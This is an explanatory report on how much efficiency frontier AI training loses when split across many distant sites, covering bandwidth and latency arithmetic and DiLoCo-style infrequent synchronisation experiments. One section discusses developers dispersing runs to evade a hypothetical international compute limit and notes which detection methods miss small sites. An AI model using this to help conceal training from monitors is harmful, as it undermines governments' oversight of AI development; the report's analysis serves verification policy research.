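# Efficiency losses from splitting frontier AI training across many small sites

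## What training needs from a network, and why anyone would split it

Developers normally train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, in a few very large data centres, where tens of thousands of specialised chips work on a single job over very fast links. They can also spread the job over many smaller sites far apart. A site here is one physical location whose chips share fast internal links and reach other locations over slower ones. Spreading the work causes an efficiency loss, meaning the run takes longer, uses more computing or costs more than the same run in one place. Companies care about the size of this loss because few locations have enough electricity for the largest runs. Governments care because an international limit on AI training would be much easier to enforce if large runs had to happen in large, visible places.

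### How a model learns

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. The developer first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The chips then repeat a cycle called the training step hundreds of thousands of times.

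*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) divides the training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes sequences of tokens and predicts the next token at every position. In the backward pass, the chips calculate the gradients, which measure how the prediction error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The chips then repeat both passes on more text and add up the gradients. Finally, in the update, a rule called the optimiser uses the summed gradients to adjust the parameters.

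The text used for one training update is called a batch. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 used about 3.2 million tokens per batch, which Avesani and colleagues equate to some 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a training guide from Hugging Face, gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual range for recent models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on about 14 trillion tokens in batches of roughly 60 million, which works out to some 230,000 updates.

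Each of those updates starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so chips can share the work within a batch but cannot simply work on a thousand successive batches at once. Using enormous batches does not solve this because, as Hugging Face explains, beyond a certain size each token contributes less to the model and some of the computing is wasted.

A single chip could not train a frontier model. Avesani and colleagues estimate, in a deliberately rough calculation, that one chip would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and 1.3 billion is small by current standards. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs another four to ten times that for gradients and intermediate results. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes.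 *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 10,000 or 100,000 chips as the scale for a frontier model. A training run's compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its chips perform.

### Sharing the work among chips

The simplest way to share a batch is data parallelism. Each participant holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own part of the batch. Before each update, all replicas combine their gradients so that they make the same change and stay identical. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of chips, as long as the model fits on the device and communication is not a bottleneck.

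The gradient has one value per parameter, so each replica has to exchange about as much data as the model contains. Avesani and colleagues describe a small case with eight chips and a model of 128 million parameters. In each update, every chip computes on its own, then joins the others in combining a 256-megabyte block of gradients. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the block would be 200 gigabytes.

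Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data. A language model's layers process text one after another, and each machine in a chain holds some of them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight chips could hold twelve each. Each machine passes its intermediate results, the activations, to the next machine, and during the backward pass the corresponding gradients travel the other way. In the small model from the tutorial, each link in the chain carries about 50 megabytes in each direction for every 32,768 tokens. The total depends on how much text passes through and how wide the layers are, and does not grow directly with the number of layers. A machine cannot work on a portion of text until its neighbour has sent the results for that portion. Engineers cut the text into smaller portions to keep the machines busy, which changes the timing of the traffic without reducing it.

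Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. In the same small model, it requires chips to exchange data every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Because these exchanges are so frequent, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a single machine and use data and pipeline parallelism over longer distances. Large runs combine all three techniques, so a replica commonly occupies many chips.

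The chips work in step, so a machine or site that finishes its share late, called a straggler, holds up the rest. Avesani and colleagues note that a few slow workers can delay the whole job even when the amount of data stays the same.

### Bandwidth and latency

How well a link handles this traffic depends on its bandwidth and its latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second. Latency is the time a signal takes to reach the other end, however little data it carries.

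Links inside a data centre run at hundreds of gigabits per second. NVIDIA lists network adapters of 800 gigabits per second and a newer model that reaches 1.6 terabits per second for each chip. Home connections are thousands of times slower, particularly for uploads. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing behind AI, takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Good fibre is faster. AT&T's network, the fastest fixed network in the United States in the first half of 2026, had a median upload speed of about 321 megabits per second, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report*.

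One data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second can send the 200-gigabyte block described above in four seconds, and a data centre has thousands of links working at once. The AT&T line would take about 83 minutes and the typical home line more than seven hours, while a training step often lasts only a few seconds.

Spending more, by contrast, does little to reduce latency. Light in optical fibre needs about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross 4,800 kilometres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 100 milliseconds for an ordinary business internet connection. Delays this long matter little to replicas that exchange gradients every few seconds, but they make tensor parallelism unworkable, since light covers only 300 kilometres of fibre in 1.5 milliseconds.

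### Reasons to split a run

Power is the main commercial reason to split a training run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, which few places can supply. Among existing gas plants in the eastern United States, Epoch AI found about 800 megawatts of spare capacity at the best single location and more than 10 gigawatts across 23 plants. Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid were taking over 55 months. Epoch AI's analysts still expected companies to build the largest campuses they could and to link distant sites only when they had no better option, because a run is simpler to manage on one campus.

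Another reason to split training is to use idle chips. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, while the largest data centres each held around 300,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Some of the rest sits idle for long periods, but nobody knows how much of it a training project could use.

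A developer might also split training to escape notice. Barnett describes a regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and gather all chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Training across many small, unmonitored clusters is among the main ways Barnett lists for a developer to defeat this regime. No such international limit exists, so the motive is hypothetical for now. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call splitting a run to avoid oversight "compute structuring". They judge that recent methods have made it much more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

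Developers may be tempted to split training across small sites because a single large site is easy to detect. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), enough for power-grid analysts to spot. The equipment that cools the chips usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group finds data centres, also lists rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as features visible in satellite images. Diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, which local authorities often publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors acting for governments could also use infrared imaging, site visits and the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment.

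These methods work less well on small sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that its database misses many sites below 100 megawatts. As of 3 December 2026, it estimates that the database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI is a private research group using commercial images, so its coverage doesn't show much about what an intelligence agency could find. Some checks do not depend on a site's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip as measures that could still work if a developer split a training run across relatively small clusters.

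### One developer with many sites, or many volunteers

Policy discussions often conflate two arrangements that Kryś and colleagues propose to name separately. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant pools of chips that it controls or rents, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and, in the ideal case, no central body is in charge, though projects so far have kept some central coordination. Their example is the start-up Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors on several continents trained over the internet. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both arrangements. "Dispersed run" can serve as a neutral term for any run that spans several sites.

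A developer hiding from a limit would fit neither description well. It would have one owner and one plan, like a company, but its connections might be more like the volunteers', since Epoch AI considers even a group of large sites easy to track when a dedicated fibre network joins them. Company runs have excellent links, so they probably understate what such a developer would lose. Volunteer runs have realistic links, but they also lose efficiency when strangers' machines drop out or return false results, and a single owner would avoid much of that.

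### Three losses, and the compute penalty

A dispersed run can lose efficiency because its chips spend time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of time that chips spend computing. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process. If the exchange between replicas takes another second, utilisation is 80 per cent. If the exchange runs over the public internet and takes 60 seconds, utilisation falls to 6.25 per cent.

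The obvious remedy is to exchange results less often. In the same example, an exchange after every 500 steps would lift utilisation above 97 per cent. But replicas that train alone drift apart, so the merged model may have learned less than it would have from the same number of operations in lockstep. DiLoCo, a family of methods designed to keep this shortfall small, has replicas train alone for many steps and then merge their changes through a second optimiser.

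Running many sites also adds overhead. Epoch AI mentions additional points of failure, more complicated scheduling and saving of progress, separate permits for each location, and the need for skilled staff at every site. Some of these burdens lower goodput, the share of allotted machine time that goes into training steps that count, after failures and restarts, while others only add expense.

The compute penalty measures the loss from weaker updates. It is the compute a dispersed run needs to reach a given model quality, divided by the compute a single-site run needs to reach the same quality. A penalty of 1 means no loss. Quality must be held fixed because a dispersed run can always stop after the same number of FLOP as a single-site run and produce a worse model.

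Suppose a developer could train a model at one site in 100 days, using 10,000 chips that never waited. The table shows how each kind of loss affects that run.

| Run | Compute penalty | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1.0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 million |
| Chips wait a fifth of the time | 1.0 | 10,000 | 125 | 1.25 million |
| Updates teach less | 1.5 | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5 million |
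| Updates teach less, with more chips | 1.5 | 15,000 | 100 | 1.5 million |
| Extra fibre and staff only | 1.0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 million, plus fibre and staff |

Waiting costs 25 days and the money to keep the chips for longer, but it adds no FLOP. Weaker updates raise the FLOP by half, and the developer can choose whether to pay in time or in chips. (The fourth row assumes that the additional chips do not weaken the updates further.)

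Published estimates of the loss depend on whether the replicas stay identical. Epoch AI calculated that a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites, with dedicated fibre and an exchange after every batch, would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run and less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. The replicas in that plan stay identical, so splitting the run would not increase the computation needed. For DiLoCo, Epoch AI reads the experimental results as showing that eight replicas need about 1.5 times the compute of one, even if no chip spends time waiting.

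## Calculations of how much data must pass between sites

Suppose a developer splits an ordinary training run between several sites by data parallelism and changes nothing else. Before each update, the sites must combine their gradients, and three quantities determine how long that exchange takes:

time per update = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

Bandwidth here means the speed of one site's connection to the others. The number of bits per parameter depends on how precisely the chips record each gradient value, and is commonly 32 or 16.

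The factor of 2 arises because the sites must first add up their gradients and then distribute the total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive it for any number of participants, N. At least N − 1 messages must be sent before any participant can hold the complete sum of one value. The other N − 1 participants then each need at least one more message to receive the result. That makes at least 2(N − 1) messages, or an average of 2(N − 1)/N per participant, which is 1 for two sites, 1.75 for eight, and close to 2 for large numbers. Standard methods of combining gradients already reach this minimum, so better routing cannot reduce it.

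### From a home connection to dedicated fibre

Epoch AI applies the formula to a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, each update requires 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits, which takes a little over 8 days to send at 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek's run needed about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years. To finish each exchange within ten minutes at that speed, the developer would have to limit the model to about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of V3's size. Recording the gradients at 16 bits would only halve the transfer time.

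A business connection of 10 gigabits per second is 167 times faster, so each update of the same model would take about 72 minutes and the full set 32 years. *CrossPipe* (2025), a study of training across data centres, gives a similar speed, about 11.3 gigabits per second, for links that use less specialised networking hardware.

Dedicated fibre can carry data much faster. Epoch AI's plan links 23 sites in a 4,800-kilometre ring, with each site connected to both of its neighbours at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. The table applies all these speeds, and that of a single 400-gigabit data-centre link, to the 671-billion-parameter model at 32 bits.

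| Connection at each site | Time per update | Time for 235,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Home line, 60 megabits per second | 8 days | over 5,000 years |
| Business line, 10 gigabits per second | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| One data-centre link, 400 gigabits per second | 107 seconds | 292 days |
| Dedicated ring, 6 petabits per second to each neighbour | 28 milliseconds | under 2 hours |

To finish in 100 days, the run could spend only about 37 seconds on each update, including computing time. Even if the chips kept computing throughout the exchange, each site would need a connection of about 1.2 terabits per second, roughly 120 times the capacity of the business line.

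Epoch AI designed the ring for a far larger model with 72 trillion parameters. One set of its gradients at 16 bits is about 1.15 petabits, which takes roughly 190 milliseconds to send. The factor of 2 cancels out because each site sends in both directions around the ring at once. The signal's travel time brings the total to about 220 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 seconds of computing per update. The ring needs 30 times the bandwidth of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 terabits per second.

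The formula gives the shortest possible transfer time, and real networks are slower. Li, Golden and colleagues at Meta (2026) observed in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that links between regions lost data packets more than 20 times as often as links within a building, and a network must send lost packets again. However, some of the transfer can happen during computation. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, so the chips can start exchanging the last layer's gradients while they compute those of earlier layers. This overlap can save at most as much time as the computing takes. It could save nearly all of the 220 milliseconds on the fibre ring, but on the home line it would help much only if each update took days to compute.

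*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google's training of a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over ordinary links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. For eight replicas at 16 bits, the formula gives roughly one to three minutes per exchange if each replica has that bandwidth to itself. In the test, ordinary data parallelism ran more than 10 to 20 times slower than Google's method, which synchronises rarely. The Google team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth, although a developer without access to dedicated fibre could not do so.

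Below a certain bandwidth, a second site is not worth using. *GeoTrain* (2026) describes software that plans how to divide training among unequal sites. The paper simulates three sites with 10 milliseconds of delay between them and bandwidths from 0.5 to 100 gigabits per second. At the lowest bandwidths, both GeoTrain and a rival planner put all the work on one site. As bandwidth rose, they began to use several sites, and at high bandwidth communication no longer limited the run.

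### Distance and delay

The formula leaves out latency. Engineers include it with a simple model in which the time to deliver a message is the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, but actual delays are longer. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 kilometres apart. Light would take about 10 milliseconds to make that round trip through a straight fibre.

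A delay like this adds little to a large transfer that happens once per update. On the business line, 100 milliseconds of latency would add about 0.002 per cent to a 72-minute exchange. On the fibre ring, latency would account for most of the same model's 28-millisecond exchange, but the total is too short to matter.

Latency slows small messages much more than large ones. Li and colleagues connected clusters through up to 500 kilometres of spooled fibre and found that throughput could not exceed the message size divided by the latency. Over 500 kilometres the delay is at least 2.5 milliseconds, so 8-megabyte messages sent one after another could not exceed 3.2 gigabytes per second, whatever the link's bandwidth. For 2-gigabyte messages the ceiling is 250 times higher, and the link's bandwidth becomes the limit.

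The number of messages that must wait for one another also matters. With data parallelism between buildings, Li and colleagues count two crossings per update, one to combine the gradients and one to distribute the new parameters. With pipeline parallelism between buildings, activations and their gradients cross for every small portion of the batch and every block of layers, which came to hundreds of crossings per update in a simulation of Meta's production workload. At 5 milliseconds each, two crossings would take a hundredth of a second, while 300 in sequence would take 1.5 seconds, nearly a third of the 4.8 seconds that Epoch AI's plan allows for an update. Engineers can reduce the lost time by giving machines other portions of text to work on while they wait.

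Data parallelism can lose its advantage if each update requires many small exchanges. In another of Li and colleagues' simulations, 1,024 GPUs passed data around a ring in 62 separate exchanges per update, and raising the latency to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 kilometres of fibre, lengthened the training step sharply. NVIDIA avoids this by combining gradients within each data centre first, so that only the combined result crosses the long link, and by overlapping that transfer with other work. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs divided between Chicago and Ashburn and kept over 96 per cent of the throughput of a single site, so distance alone caused little loss between two well-connected sites.

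### Why larger models need less traffic per operation

A model with ten times as many parameters has gradients ten times as large. The computation per update grows faster, because larger models can also use larger batches effectively.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. A batch therefore takes 6 × parameters × tokens in the batch operations, while the gradient exchange moves 2 × parameters × bits per parameter bits. Dividing the traffic by the operations cancels the parameters, so the traffic per operation depends only on gradient precision and batch size, and it halves when the batch doubles.

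Nobody knows exactly how fast batches can grow before the extra tokens stop helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that batch size can grow with the cube root of the parameter count. Epoch AI's fibre plan relies on later work by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that it can grow with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. If a developer made a model 100 times larger and trained it on 100 times as much text, the update would be 100 times as large, while the computation per update would be about 460 times as large under the cube-root rule and 1,000 times as large under the square-root rule.

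The advantage shrinks for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. The replicas must still exchange gradients for all the parameters, but the computation depends on the active ones. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model has 4 trillion active parameters, so it generates 18 times as much traffic per operation as a model that uses every parameter for every token. (The activations in pipeline parallelism follow a different rule, the square-cube law, which also favours large models.)

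If training must finish by a fixed deadline, even ordinary models need faster links as they grow. Under the common rule known as Chinchilla scaling, training data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger needs 100 times the computation, and 100 times the computing power to finish in the same number of days. Each update then takes less time to compute. Epoch AI estimates that this time falls with the 0.7 power of model size, or to about a fifth for a tenfold increase. The gradients are ten times larger, so the links need about 50 times the bandwidth to keep up, even though the larger model does more computation for each bit sent.

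### Theoretical limits on any cluster

Data movement would eventually limit training even at a single site. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among chips, and used it to estimate how large a three-month run could be. For H100s with standard data-centre links, utilisation falls noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run within three months. The simulator does not model chip failures, so these estimates are optimistic in that respect.

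Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the second limit from the time chips need for exchanges that must happen one after another. A 120-layer model divided by tensor parallelism needs at least 480 of these exchanges per update, two per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At 9 microseconds per exchange, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion updates fit in three months. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens of training data per parameter, that is enough to train a model of roughly 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

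The same calculation shows why developers keep tensor parallelism inside one site. If each exchange had to cross 1,000 kilometres, it would take at least 5 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds, and an update would take at least 2.4 seconds. Even with unlimited chips and bandwidth, the largest model that could finish training in three months would have about 650 billion parameters and use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4.

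Data parallelism avoids most of this problem, but both it and the theoretical limits depend on large batches. When Epoch AI replaced its cautious assumption about batch growth with a faster rate from a 2024 study, the point at which utilisation falls moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Its later plan for 23 sites involves a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which exceeds the original threshold. The plan assumes that batches contain 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 4 million in the 2024 calculation, and that engineers have solved the coordination problems within each data centre. If batches that large waste computation, the plan would need more frequent updates, each requiring an exchange of data between sites.

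These calculations assume that every update is the same as it would be at a single site, so splitting the run adds waiting time but requires no extra compute. A developer with slow links would drop that assumption to send less data. For the home line, exchanging updates every 500 steps, as in some DiLoCo experiments, would cut the time from 5,000 years to about ten. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would then cut it to little more than one. The formula does not account for the quality of the resulting model, so only training experiments can measure how much these savings reduce training efficiency.

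## Experiments on synchronising sites less often

If sites on the 10-gigabit business line exchanged results only once every 500 updates, the transfers for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take a little over three weeks instead of 32 years. But the replicas would drift apart between exchanges. Researchers can measure how much this drift reduces the model's quality by varying the synchronisation interval, H, which is the number of updates each replica makes between exchanges.

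Synchronising less often is an older idea than today's language models. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, each step changes every parameter in proportion to its gradient. In local SGD, several replicas run SGD separately and average their parameters only occasionally. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that on convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the lowest point, local SGD needs no more gradient calculations than replicas that communicate at every step. It can reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, which is 500 for a run of 250,000 steps. The proof does not guarantee the same saving for language models, because training them is not a convex problem.

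### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this approach to language models at Google DeepMind. Their method repeats the following round:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H steps on its own data with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. Replica m finishes with parameters θₘ.
3. Each replica calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
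4. The replicas exchange these differences and average them to get Δ.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

*SNOO* (2025), a study of the outer optimiser, writes the last step as two equations:

b ← μb + Δ

θ ← θ − η(μb + Δ)

Here b is a running record of past differences, called momentum. μ sets how much of the record is kept each round, and the outer learning rate η sets the size of the step. This rule is Nesterov momentum. Douillard and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Each difference contains one value per parameter, so a single exchange moves as much data as a gradient exchange in ordinary training, but it happens only once every H steps.

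### Why plain averaging does worse

If μ is 0 and η is 1, the equations reduce to averaging the replicas' parameters. Douillard and colleagues found that outer optimisers without momentum performed poorly, and that Nesterov momentum worked best.

Momentum makes faster progress than plain averaging in directions where successive rounds agree. If the average difference in some direction is the same every round, then with the 2023 settings b builds up to ten times that difference, and the outer step grows to seven times it. If the difference changes sign every round, the step stays about as large as a single difference. Plain averaging would move the model by one round's difference in both cases.

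Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, measured the benefit of momentum on a model of 178 million parameters with eight replicas and H = 30. Ordinary data parallelism reached a loss, the average prediction error on text held back from training, of 2.881. DiLoCo reached 2.950 with momentum and 2.990 without it, even with a tuned outer learning rate. Momentum therefore closed a little over a third of the gap.

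Researchers do not fully understand why the outer optimiser helps. Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, found that it does so even with a single replica, when there are no others to average with. On a model of 160 million parameters, it reached the final loss of ordinary AdamW in up to 6.3 per cent fewer steps. A smoother variant that averages at every step saved 8.7 to 10.1 per cent of steps on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

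These gains complicate comparisons between dispersed and single-site training. A developer with one site could use the same outer optimiser, so a DiLoCo run that only matches ordinary data parallelism has probably still lost some efficiency.

### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60 to 400 million parameters on web text. In the main test, eight replicas started from a 150-million-parameter model that had already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, and each then completed 128 rounds of 500 steps. The researchers reported perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower perplexity is better.

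| Run | Relative compute | Relative time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with batches eight times larger | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas, H = 500 | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many updates | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same compute and training time, while communicating 500 times less. But a single replica trained for eight times as long, with the same total compute, produced a better model. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that DiLoCo uses operations and data less efficiently, and attributed this to its outer updates behaving like updates from an oversized batch. The data-parallel baseline also used batches eight times larger than the single replica's, which made the baseline easier to beat.

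Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent and cut traffic to a twentieth. However, the models were trained on far more data than is optimal for their size, and this overtraining may have hidden part of the loss from drift. The single replica alone trained on about 46 billion tokens, some 15 times the usual amount for 150 million parameters.

### Sending the model in fragments

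DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* notes that it leaves peak traffic unchanged. The links are idle for hundreds of steps, and then every site must send a full set of differences while its chips wait.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, spread this burst over the whole interval by dividing the model's layers into fragments and exchanging them in turn. For example, with H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment is still exchanged once every 100 steps, so the total traffic is the same as in ordinary DiLoCo, but each burst is half the size. For a 24-layer model in fragments of three layers, the peak fell to an eighth of that in ordinary DiLoCo.

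The replicas also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives, each replica applies the outer update to the old shared values of that fragment. It then takes the midpoint between the result and its own current values, which keeps part of what it learned during the transfer. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. The researchers recommend no more than five steps, because longer overlaps saved little extra time in their simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters.

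In the main comparison, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45 with either Streaming DiLoCo at H = 100 or data parallelism. Streaming DiLoCo reduced total traffic from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Synchronising every 100 steps cut traffic a hundredfold, and recording each difference with fewer bits cut it another fourfold. The researchers estimated that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, training would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, against 1,097 hours for data parallelism and 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth.

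That test used only two replicas, which is the easiest case because the loss grows as replicas are added. DiLoCo also needs two extra copies of the model, one for the shared parameters and one for the momentum, which raise the memory needed for parameters and optimiser data by two thirds. With Streaming DiLoCo, the chips hold these copies for only one fragment of the model at a time, which cuts the extra memory to about 2 per cent for a model of 100 billion parameters.

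### How the loss changes with the interval

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test of H, the number of training steps between synchronisations, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of several sizes with H set to 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300, and searched for the best outer learning rate each time. Every model did worst at H = 1. Above that, the loss rose with H, but less steeply for larger models.

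Drift is unlikely to explain the poor result at H = 1, since replicas that exchange at every step cannot drift far. In single-replica experiments by Defazio and colleagues, the benefit of outer momentum grew as the interval lengthened to 64 steps, but had vanished by 128. The outer optimiser may therefore help more at a moderate interval than at H = 1, while a long interval adds drift.

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues found that the loss from ordinary training falls with the 0.095 power of model size when the training data grow in proportion. On that curve, lowering the loss by 1 per cent takes a model about 11 per cent larger and 11 per cent more text, or about 23 per cent more compute. When Horoi and colleagues lengthened the interval from 30 to 240 steps, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008. That is an increase of only 2 per cent, but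 it corresponds to roughly half as much compute again. (The conversion is rough, because the two groups used different training text.)

Larger models might tolerate longer intervals for two reasons. Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that separate replicas' changes interfere with one another less when a model has more parameters. Batch size may also matter. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly when training with outer momentum stays stable on a simplified problem. Above a certain batch size within each replica, longer intervals eventually make training more stable, and below it they make training less stable. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size for DiLoCo grows with roughly the square root of model size, so larger models could be above that threshold.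 However, the theory assumes plain SGD within each replica, and Sharma and colleagues tested its predictions only on networks of up to 1 billion parameters.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight replicas. The table shows their results after 10 billion tokens and the simulated utilisation on 100-megabit-per-second links.

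| Interval | Approximate number of exchanges | Perplexity | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 19,000 | 17.53 | 1% |
| H = 100 | 190 | 18.65 | 36% |
| H = 500 | 38 | 22.67 | 74% |
| H = 1,000 | 19 | 28.17 | 85% |

In these experiments, larger models tolerated infrequent synchronisation less well. Synchronising every 1,000 steps did little harm to a model of 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models of 600 million and 1.5 billion.

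The short runs probably explain part of the disagreement. At H = 1,000, the outer optimiser updated the model only 19 times, compared with 235 times in a run of 235,000 steps. Tripling the training data narrowed the perplexity gap between H = 100 and ordinary training from 6.4 to 4.5 per cent. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also used the same outer learning rate at every interval, although Charles and colleagues had found that the best value rises with H. The smallest model was also trained on different text. Even so, the favourable trend reported by Charles and colleagues extends only to H = 300, so it offers little support for intervals of 500 or 1,000 steps on large models.

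### Bandwidth for a large model

Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth would keep the chips busy while training a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3. They estimated that each step would take 26 seconds to compute. The table shows the bandwidth needed, in gigabits per second.

| Interval | For 50% utilisation | For 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
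| Ordinary data parallelism | 126.5 | 268.3 |
| H = 10 | 19.3 | 126.5 |
| H = 50 | 3.6 | 28.1 |
| H = 100 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| H = 300 | 0.7 | 6.2 |

A direct calculation gives a similar figure. One set of differences at 16 bits is about 6.5 trillion bits, and 100 steps take 2,600 seconds. At 50 per cent utilisation, sending the set takes as long as the computing, which requires about 2.5 gigabits per second with two sites. The requirement approaches about 5 gigabits per second as the number of sites grows.

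Reaching 90 per cent utilisation takes a link about nine times faster than reaching 50 per cent, because the transfer can take only a ninth as long as the computing. At H = 300, a business line of 10 gigabits per second would be enough. A home line of 60 megabits per second would be far too slow even at H = 500, where each exchange would take about 30 hours after only 3.6 hours of computing.

The simulation models only waiting time. It assumes that bandwidth inside each site is never the bottleneck, and it does not estimate how much quality a model of this size would lose at H = 100 or H = 300.

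### Better outer optimisers and flexible intervals

Several groups have tried to recover the lost quality in the past year. Horoi and colleagues borrowed from model merging, in which researchers combine separately trained versions of a model into one. The merged model often performs worse than the versions it combines because their changes conflict. These conflicts grow the longer the versions train separately, much as DiLoCo loses more quality as H grows.

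Their method, IsoLoCo, treats the averaged difference for each layer as a matrix, splits it into separate directions of change, and gives them all the same strength before applying momentum. Most of the benefit came from weakening a few dominant directions. The table compares losses for the 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 2.881 for this model.

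| Steps between exchanges | Loss with DiLoCo | Loss with IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 60 | 2.957 | 2.907 |
| 120 | 2.976 | 2.944 |
| 240 | 3.008 | 2.991 |

IsoLoCo nearly eliminates the penalty from synchronising less often at H = 30, but its advantage over DiLoCo shrinks from 0.061 to 0.017 at H = 240, so it helps least at the long intervals that slow links require. At 1 billion parameters, Horoi and colleagues tested only H = 30, where IsoLoCo lowered the loss from 2.450 to 2.421.

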